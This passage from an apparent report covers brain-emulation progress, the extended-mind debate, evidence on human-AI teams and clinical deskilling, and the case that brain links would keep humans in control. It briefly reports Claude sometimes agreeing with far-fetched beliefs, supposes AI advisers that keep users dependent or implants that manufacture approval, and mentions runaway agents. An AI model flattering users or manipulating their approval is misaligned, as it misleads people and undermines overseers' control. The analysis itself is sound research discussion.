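By these estimates, the hardware for one human emulation already exists. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, and the largest AI companies own far more chips than the table requires. Moving data between the chips is a harder problem. Over the past two decades, processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. Over 20 years, that compounds to about 59,000-fold for processing and 29-fold for links. Brain emulation depends heavily on these links because any neuron may need to signal to thousands of others, many of them on different chips. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could greatly reduce the load, though few researchers use them yet on ordinary AI chips.

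All these estimates are for models that can't form long-term memories. Zanichelli and colleagues also left out hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and divided each neuron into at most five compartments. If a faithful model needs hundreds per neuron, it will take more computing power than they estimated.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has already run a model with 86 billion neurons, using 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. The team gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They had no wiring map, so they estimated the connections from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. The model shows that a computer can simulate that many simple neurons, but the network it simulated was mostly guesswork.

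### The worm that still isn't emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. A map of its wiring has been available since 1986, and any laptop could run a model of its nervous system, so critics of emulation often ask why nobody has copied even this animal.

Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have been trying to simulate a worm since 2011. Their model can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated brain drives the body and gets no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, has that feedback, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's neurons, and the team set the connection strengths by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity. Different values can often produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove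 that the model works as the worm does.

Much of the difficulty is practical. The worm bends and twists under the microscope, so researchers lose track of its neurons, and most of those neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of the spikes found in human brains. Its wiring also varies more than is commonly thought, and 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections differ between some worms of the same age. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving at the same rate.

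The defence of emulation is therefore that the worm project had a sound method but too little data, which is the general conclusion of *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). This is reasonable, but the same shortage applies to people, who have nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm and would not consent to most of the experiments.

### The fruit fly

In 2024, the FlyWire project finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the map took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to model nearly the whole brain with simple integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on the chemical the neuron was likely to release. The only number they had to choose was a single scale for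 the strength of all synapses. They set it so that a realistic signal from the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The model then predicted which other neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and what would happen if an experimenter switched particular neurons on or off. The team could compare 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 percent were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it is the best evidence so far that researchers can infer a good deal about function from wiring. However, the tests covered only feeding and grooming, which are short reactions to a clear stimulus. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas those in a living fly are always active. The model also cannot learn, and it treats dopamine as if it simply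 excited other cells.

In 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu owns shares, claimed to have gone further by connecting an emulated fly brain to a simulated body. Critics objected that the moving body made the brain model look more complete than it was. A real fly coordinates its legs largely in its nerve cord, which contains about 33,000 neurons and isn't in the FlyWire brain map. Developers of simulated flies usually fill that gap with separate control software. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues got a simulated fly to walk and fly convincingly using only an artificial neural network, with no map of a fly's brain. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is right. The evidence would be stronger if disabling a particular neuron made the simulated fly fail in the same way as a living one, including in behaviour not used to set up the model.

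Schons would require an emulation to include accurate wiring and activity, learning, and at least some of the effects of hormones and non-neuronal cells. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

### Why a brain model is not a copy of a person

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. They might learn from thousands of tissue samples how one type of neuron behaves and apply the result to every neuron of that type. This makes sense for general rules of how neurons behave but not for memories, which probably depend on connections that differ from person to person. Averaging the wiring of two people would be like averaging two novels letter by letter. A generic brain might have human reflexes and drives but not know anybody's name, and it might have to learn to speak.

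Copying a particular woman would require a complete scan of her brain, in addition to all the general knowledge. A partial scan would give her little. The Fudan team based its model on a coarse scan of one of the researchers, and the model contains none of his memories. Her body matters too, since her skill at the piano depends partly on the length of her fingers and the strength of her muscles. An emulation with a different simulated body might have to relearn how to play.

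All this assumes that a preserved brain still contains the memories. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this for *What are memories made of?*, published in PLOS One in 2025. About 70 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections, rather than through finer molecular details. They disagreed on which physical features a scan would need to capture. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could in principle recover any long-term memories from a well-preserved brain was about 40 percent, with a similar figure for building an emulation from one. One co-author founded a company that preserves people after death, but the answers come from the neuroscientists surveyed. Those answers do not amount to an endorsement, though they show that many experts take the idea seriously.

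A fairly simple test could show whether memories had survived. Before the scan, the woman could write down facts that only she knew and seal them in an envelope. A simulation trained on her letters and videos could answer questions about them correctly only by luck, while an emulation could remember them. Correct answers would show that the copying had worked, but not whether the emulation was conscious or was really her.

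### When emulations might arrive

The neuroscientists' median dates for the first emulations were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons thinks emulations could come much sooner, with a good one of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. That is less than he estimates the human wiring map alone would cost at current prices, so his budget depends on prices continuing to fall. He calls these dates optimistic and says that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Even a 50-year delay would put the first human emulation in the 2090s, decades before the survey's median.

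Schons based his dates on trends and on conversations with dozens of experts, many of whom work on these methods and may be too hopeful about them. The survey reached a wider group, most of whom have never had to think about what an emulation would cost. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also expects emulation to happen, probably in a few decades, but one of the 2025 report's authors works at the institute. The forecasts for small animals will be easier to check. If nobody has produced a convincing fly emulation by 2034, Schons's date for a human emulation will look much too early.

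More money could help, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. AI already helps to trace neurons and may help to design experiments. Schons doubts that it will speed up every step, because tissue still has to absorb chemicals and be scanned under microscopes. His late-2040s date for emulating a human is close to the later AGI forecasts in an earlier section and well after the earlier ones. On most of those forecasts, AGI would arrive before anyone could become software.

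## People and AI working together without implants

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman wrote that humans and machines had already been merging for a few years, too gradually for most people to notice. He doesn't think the merge has to wait for brain emulation or even an implant. As evidence, he said that phones tell us what to do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He had become extremely addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to stop.

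These are odd examples of merger, because in each a machine influences a person, but the two don't act as one. Strad, a recent graduate posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a friendlier case that a person with a phone or a chatbot can do noticeably more than a person without one, and that this difference matters more than whether a wire connects the person to the device. Strad concedes that people with these devices still feel like normal humans using tools. Philosophers have been arguing since the 1990s about whether a tool can be part of someone's mind.

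### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's thinking comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It uses the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Good players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

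Clark and Chalmers then made the stronger claim that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the brain. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds "53rd Street" and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone to the wrong place, even though his brain would have been the same.

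The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this second claim the more contentious one. It is fairly easy to accept that a calculator does some of a person's calculating, but much stranger to say that a belief can be in someone's pocket.

Clark and Chalmers didn't want every library book to count as part of its reader's mind, so they picked out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is always there, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
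2. He can get the information out easily.
3. He accepts what it says automatically, as other people accept their own memories.
4. He accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

### An AI assistant in place of the notebook

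Suppose a woman in 2026 has an AI assistant on her phone and consults it all day. The assistant meets the first condition fairly well. She may lose her signal or reach a usage limit, but Clark and Chalmers pointed out that brains also stop working at times, as in sleep. The assistant also meets the second condition, since asking it a question takes seconds.

The third condition is met if she believes whatever the assistant tells her. If she checks its answers, as she should when they matter, she isn't treating them as memories. Accepting the answers unchecked therefore brings her closer to merging with the assistant, but leaves her less protected from its mistakes.

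The assistant mostly fails the fourth condition. Otto's notebook contains what Otto wrote in it, but the assistant composes a new answer each time, which the woman has usually never seen. Notes she asked it to keep would meet the condition, but notes it made about her on its own might not, because she may never have read them.

An AI assistant could hold some of a person's beliefs, but when it tells her something new, it is more like a well-read friend. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for cases like this. They place work with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the person.

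The Tetris argument fits the assistant better because it concerns thinking rather than belief. Clark and Chalmers mentioned a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. Someone who works out a plan by trading drafts with an assistant does something similar. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark wrote that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems partly out of non-biological resources.

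The main objection, which the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have made for years, is that a thing can affect a mind without being part of it. Spectacles, for example, change what a person sees but do not see anything themselves. Ink in a notebook also has no meaning until somebody reads it. Clark and Chalmers would answer that something counts as a belief because of how it guides action, wherever it is stored.

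An AI assistant makes both positions in this dispute harder to defend. It does far more than a notebook, so it is difficult to dismiss as just an aid. But the more of the thinking it does, the more it looks like a second thinker. A minister who reads out whatever her adviser writes has not made the adviser part of her mind, and one could as easily say that the adviser is governing. Unlike with Otto's notebook, a company runs the assistant and can change how it answers millions of people overnight.

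Philosophers may never agree on where the mind stops, but for the debate on AI risk, it matters more whether the person still improves the result and still makes the decisions.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare scores as different as accuracy and writing quality, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

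g = (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. Compared with people working alone, the pairs had a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. Compared with the better of the two partners working alone, the pairs had a g of −0.23, so on average the stronger partner would have done better alone.

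The same three researchers have since built an automated version that looks for new studies and adds them. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI and used almost entirely different experiments, but found the same pattern.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI only |
| Evidence | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
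| Pairs compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pairs compared with the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Those in the last row overlap, and the tasks were different, so the figures don't show that teamwork has got worse. But they make it hard to attribute the earlier result to old technology.

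An experiment on fake hotel reviews helps to explain the losses. People working alone spotted fakes with 55 percent accuracy, the AI managed 73 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer before choosing managed 69 percent. If the people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 48 percent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about 69 percent of those disagreements. To improve on the AI, people would have to choose the right answer in more than 69 percent of the disagreements. Their score implies that they chose it in only about 60 percent, so they must have overruled the AI too often when it was right.

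The same design gave the opposite result with photographs of birds. People scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. Their averages fit this explanation, since the pair did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46) but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

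This weakens the hope that teamwork will keep people useful as AI improves. Once an AI overtakes people at a task, their involvement is likely to lower the score below what the AI would achieve alone.

Results also depended on the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better partner when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the true effect could be zero. In over 95 percent of the combinations studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Giving each partner the parts of the job it does better seems more promising. Only three of the older experiments tried this with a division fixed in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In the 2026 data, pairs that divided the work tended to do better, although those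 studies may have differed in other ways.

Both analyses leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where one would most expect a merger to help. The finding about the better partner comes from only 171 of the 1,955 newer results, because the rest did not test the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and the reading, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Peer review is slow, so most of the experiments probably used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

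### What people added to chess computers

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating, so the result depended on strategy and skill in using the machine.

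In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that was open to any combination of people and computers. Some grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov later wrote that a weak player using a computer with a good method had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who used computers with a worse method.

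People often cite this result as proof that humans and AI should work together, but it is more than twenty years old. Mixed teams still seemed to have an edge in 2014, when the writer Kevin Kelly reported that they had won 53 games in a freestyle event and computers playing alone had won 42. These totals aren't adjusted for how many of each took part or how fast their hardware was.

Chess programs have since become so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one in a game at normal speed usually chooses a worse move. Freestyle events have mostly died out, so there is little recent evidence on how much a person still adds. The best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation allows computers. They still choose openings, direct the analysis and look for positions that the programs misjudge. But nearly all the games in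 recent world championship finals have been draws, which suggests that these efforts rarely change the result.

If the 2014 count is a fair guide, people remained useful partners for about 17 years after a computer beat the world chess champion. That is close to the fifteen years that Licklider guessed in 1960 productive symbiosis might last. People might remain useful for longer in other fields. The rules of chess define winning, but in medicine or politics somebody has to decide what to aim for, and people could keep doing that after computers take over the other work.

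### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

People can keep that job only if they notice when the machine is wrong, and they may get worse at this over time. A 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues tested whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

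The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

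One possible explanation is that doctors search less actively when they expect a marker to appear. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on. If doctors carry that habit into examinations without the software, they will miss more.

The study can't show that the software was to blame, because it didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months. Zhou noted that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the later group had more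 men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection slightly.

In a trial in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

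| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better, about what one would expect by chance.

The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss could wear off once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also have had nothing to lose, since the software hadn't helped them and they may have largely ignored it. The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the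 last phase, and beginners improve with practice anyway, which could hide a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. There is therefore little evidence that doctors lose skills permanently, though the worry is reasonable. Even a temporary loss would matter for merger, because people who use AI all day would never get the time without it that they need to recover the skill.

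Some skills are also worth losing in exchange for better results. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients, compared with 36.7 percent for doctors without it. A patient whose doctor always has the software might reasonably not care how well the doctor does without it, as long as somebody can still tell when the software has failed.

### Handing over judgement

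Losing the ability to judge what one wants would be more serious than losing a technical skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were false, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions went against their values. By this definition, someone who cares about a forest but sends the planning office an AI-written comment that doesn't express her view is disempowered, while someone who forgets how to steer by the stars because she has GPS is not.

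The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, usually because Claude agreed with a far-fetched belief. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude were rarer still.

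About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Some people asked whether to shower or eat first, while others asked the AI to write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait, then sent what it wrote.

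The researchers also looked for people who had actually been affected. They found signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). Some of these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

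These numbers are small and don't support Altman's picture of machines that decide what we think, but they are probably too low. Each conversation was rated by itself, so the ratings would miss a person who regretted a decision a week later or never realised what had happened. The study also can't show how people would have decided without Claude, and some might have taken equally bad advice from a friend. It covers one company's product, and the company's own models rated the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this leaves room for a lot of disagreement.

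Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. New models came out about then, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

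Users rated these conversations higher than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values, presumably because many of them had come back to complain. Ratings were above average where people seemed to have adopted a false belief. An AI company that relied on user ratings would therefore hear about the messages people regretted, but would mostly get good ratings for conversations that left people with false beliefs.

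## The argument that merging would keep humans in control

Experiments on human-AI teams suggest that people stop improving the result once the AI becomes the stronger partner. Elon Musk's answer is to connect people and AI more closely. In February 2017 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that people communicate far more slowly than computers and could become useless as AI spreads. He said a fast connection to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The control problem is how to keep people in charge of AI systems more intelligent than they are.

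The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will far surpass unaided humans.
2. When one party is far more capable than another, the weaker party loses control.
3. A close enough link between a brain and an AI would make the AI's abilities the person's own.
4. So people with such a link would not be the weaker party, and humans would stay in control.

The conclusion also requires the link to arrive in time and reach enough people. Forecasters disagree about the first premise mainly over dates, so most of the dispute is about the other premises.

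### Versions from Musk, Altman, Kurzweil and Chalmers

Musk explained his reasoning most fully in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published later in 2017. He described the brain as having two layers, a limbic system that produces drives such as hunger and a cortex that does most of the reasoning. An implant would add AI as a third. Musk thought people would come to treat the AI's ideas as their own, just as they say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry". He believed this would depend on bandwidth, the amount of information the link carries each second. If the link were too slow, he thought, the AI would carry on without humans, and the more separate it was, the more likely it would be to turn on them.

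He also argued that if billions of people each had their own AI, they would make decisions about the future collectively, and no single person or machine could easily dominate the others.

Musk hasn't always promised control. According to *Wiring the Brain for AI*, he said at Neuralink's 2019 launch that a fast interface would give people "the option to go along for the ride", which doesn't imply that they would be in control. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reported that Musk still presented implants as a way to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. By July 2026 he was telling *The Economist* that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that people should enjoy the ride, MyJoyOnline reported.

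Sam Altman's version is more about conflict than bandwidth. His 2017 essay argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humans would be a "biological bootloader" for AI, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a successful merge would also end the human species. Whether it would depends on who counts as human. A simpler problem is that Altman's argument doesn't show that humans would stay in control, since the members of a team can care about each other while only one of them makes the decisions.

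Ray Kurzweil denies that humans and AI will be two separate sides. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he wrote that AI is "not an alien invasion" because it evolves from within us and extends our reach, as a stick did for the first hominid to pick one up. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to put nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that at the announcement he described phones as a barrier between people and the power of AI. AI does come from human civilisation, as Kurzweil says, but that doesn't establish whom it will obey. PC Gamer responded to his prediction that AI would go "inside ourselves" with the worry that software people neither understand nor control could dominate their brains.

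David Chalmers gives the most careful version. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers lists four possible places for humans in a world with AI that surpasses them:

- Extinction: humans die out.
- Isolation: humans and AI systems have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority: humans share a world with AI systems but rank below them.
- Integration: humans become superintelligent themselves.

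Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and that it could make human lives much less significant even if the machines valued our happiness above everything else. But his version of integration goes much further than Musk's. He expects that people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely, by gradual replacement or uploading, to match the machines in the long run. Implants would then be an intermediate stage, and people would have to accept the risks that giving up the brain poses to consciousness and identity.

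His four options don't explicitly include ordinary humans staying in control of machines smarter than they are. Yet earlier in the paper he recommends building AI systems that value obeying human commands. If that worked, people could control machines more capable than themselves, and the second premise would be false.

### Whether the weaker party has to lose control

Musk supports the second premise with the history of primates. Once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats, and he said in Axios' *Elon Musk* that the same could happen to us.

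The comparison with gorillas is alarming, but it omits that people design AI systems, whereas gorillas didn't design humans and never had a chance to influence what humans want. People also often control others who know more than they do. A patient can dismiss her surgeon, for example, and shareholders can replace a chief executive whose business they barely understand.

These arrangements rely on law, and on nobody being strong enough to ignore it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replied that an AI much more powerful than us, with very different values, would have little reason to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

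Both are partly right. The weaker party loses if the stronger one has conflicting aims and can ignore the rules, but it needn't lose if the stronger one wants to do what it is told. The second premise therefore holds only if alignment fails, or if developers can't be sure it has succeeded. OpenAI's runaway agents in July 2026 are good evidence that developers can't yet be sure. This is also a problem for the third premise, because the AI connected to the implant might be misaligned too.

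### Linking a brain to a misaligned AI

A faster link to a misaligned AI doesn't align it. If an AI adviser had learned to keep its users dependent on it, an implant would let them send corrections more quickly. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, which is harder when the advice feels like their own idea.

Musk answers that the AI would not be a separate thing with its own aims, because it would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The comparison is odd because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and both die if the body starves, whereas an AI in a data centre would survive any of its users. The cortex also overrides the limbic system fairly often, as when a dieter refuses cake. An AI with the same relationship to the cortex could override our considered plans as we override a craving, and the result might still feel like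 our own decision.

The Conversation raised a more ordinary problem in a reply to Musk's Dubai talk, which is that a person linked to a machine would gain its weaknesses as well as its abilities. Its example is an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces and warns him of possible threats. Altering a picture by less than 1 percent can cause image-recognition systems to make absurd mistakes, such as classifying a person as a bicycle. A criminal who knew this could get past the guard, although an unaided human might not have been fooled.

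The best reply is that brain data could help to align the AI in the first place. Companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which show whether someone liked an answer but not why. Users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A brain recording might reveal doubt or discomfort that a thumbs-up hides. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University had volunteers wear electrode caps while watching a robot sort objects. If software detected the signal that brains produce when people notice a mistake, the robot changed its choice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, discusses training AI systems on brain data for similar reasons.

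This could work, but it supports studying brains rather than merging with AI. A few thousand volunteers could provide the data, and everyone else could use the resulting AI through a screen. The AI would also have to learn which signals to ignore. The Conversation pointed out that a machine connected to a brain would pick up fleeting thoughts and unconscious biases that the person would not want it to act on.

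A worse problem arises if the implant can also send signals into the brain. An AI trained to produce a feeling of approval could do so by acting well or by stimulating the neurons that produce it, and stimulating the neurons might be much easier. Chalmers warned about a superintelligence that fulfils our values by changing them, and such an implant would give it the means to do that.

Supporters could respond by proposing to link people only to weaker AI systems that have proved safe, and to have these human-AI pairs supervise the stronger systems. This would avoid connecting anyone to a system they can't trust. But the pairs would still have to keep up with systems that have no human brain slowing them down.

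### The speed limit

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. The same reasoning applies to a person working with an AI. Let h be the share of the original working time that has to pass through an unimproved brain, and let s be how many times faster the AI does the rest. The total speed-up S is

S = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

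As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1/h. Suppose a minister's office takes 100 hours to prepare a decision, five of which are the minister's own reading and thinking. If an AI did the other 95 hours of work a thousand times faster, that work would take under six minutes, but the whole job would still take just over five hours. That is just under 20 times faster than before, and even an infinitely fast AI could only make the job 20 times faster.

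| Share passing through the brain | Human time in a 100-hour job | Speed-up with an AI 1,000 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 hours | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 1 hour | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6 minutes | 500 | 1,000 |

An AI working alone would do the whole job a thousand times faster. To reach even half that speed, the minister would have to cut the time she spends deciding from five hours to six minutes.

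An implant could raise the cap a little. If she spent two of her five hours reading and dictating, and an implant made both instant, the cap would rise from 20 to 33. She would still spend the other three hours thinking, which a better connection wouldn't shorten. If the estimate of 10 bits a second reflects how fast people can decide things, even the two hours might not shrink by much. When Wait But Why asked Musk about the gap in thinking speed, he conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

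A stronger reply is that the minister could use the AI to take on much bigger jobs, still spending five hours on each, instead of doing the same job faster. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed job size. A captain decides where a ship goes without attending to every stroke of the engine, and a larger ship doesn't need more of the captain's time. On this view, people could remain in control by making only the most important decisions.

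That is a good defence if people can tell which decisions those are. In a much bigger job, the minister's five hours have to cover many more choices, and she would probably depend on the AI to pick the ones she sees. If she is also competing with offices that have no minister, she can speed up only by reducing her own share of the work. The number h therefore limits the pair's speed and roughly measures how much human scrutiny the work gets. Raising the limit means giving up some of the scrutiny that the implant was supposed to preserve.

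Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a related conclusion about consent. In this model, a person's capacity for genuine consent depends on the brain's processing capacity B and on the flow of information F between brain and machine. Since the brain has to handle everything that flows through it, F cannot exceed B, which gives

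consent capacity = g(B, F) ≤ g(B, B)

The right-hand side stays the same however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura has no data to support this result, which follows almost directly from an assumption that the brain itself must do the processing that makes consent valid. Someone who counts the machine as part of the person's mind, as Clark and Chalmers might, could reject that assumption. As a remedy, Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, but also assumes that larger organoids would pose a greater risk to the user's identity.

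### Whether the link would arrive in time

Musk told Wait But Why that nobody should develop superintelligence too long before a brain link is ready. On current plans, superintelligence seems set to arrive too long before the link. Even Kurzweil, who is more optimistic than almost anyone, expects the link in the late 2030s, after his 2029 date for human-level AI. On his dates, unaided people would live for roughly a decade alongside machines that can outthink them.

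The companies developing this technology are still far from merging humans with AI. Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed alongside Kurzweil was a non-working mock-up. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reported that Neuralink hopes to start implanting healthy people by 2030. So far, its implants help people give commands but don't help them reason.

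Naomi Bashkansky gives the most hopeful date in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), where she predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking. That would be before most forecast dates for AGI. However, her career now depends on the technology, since she left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. The technology would also speed up only the messages people send.

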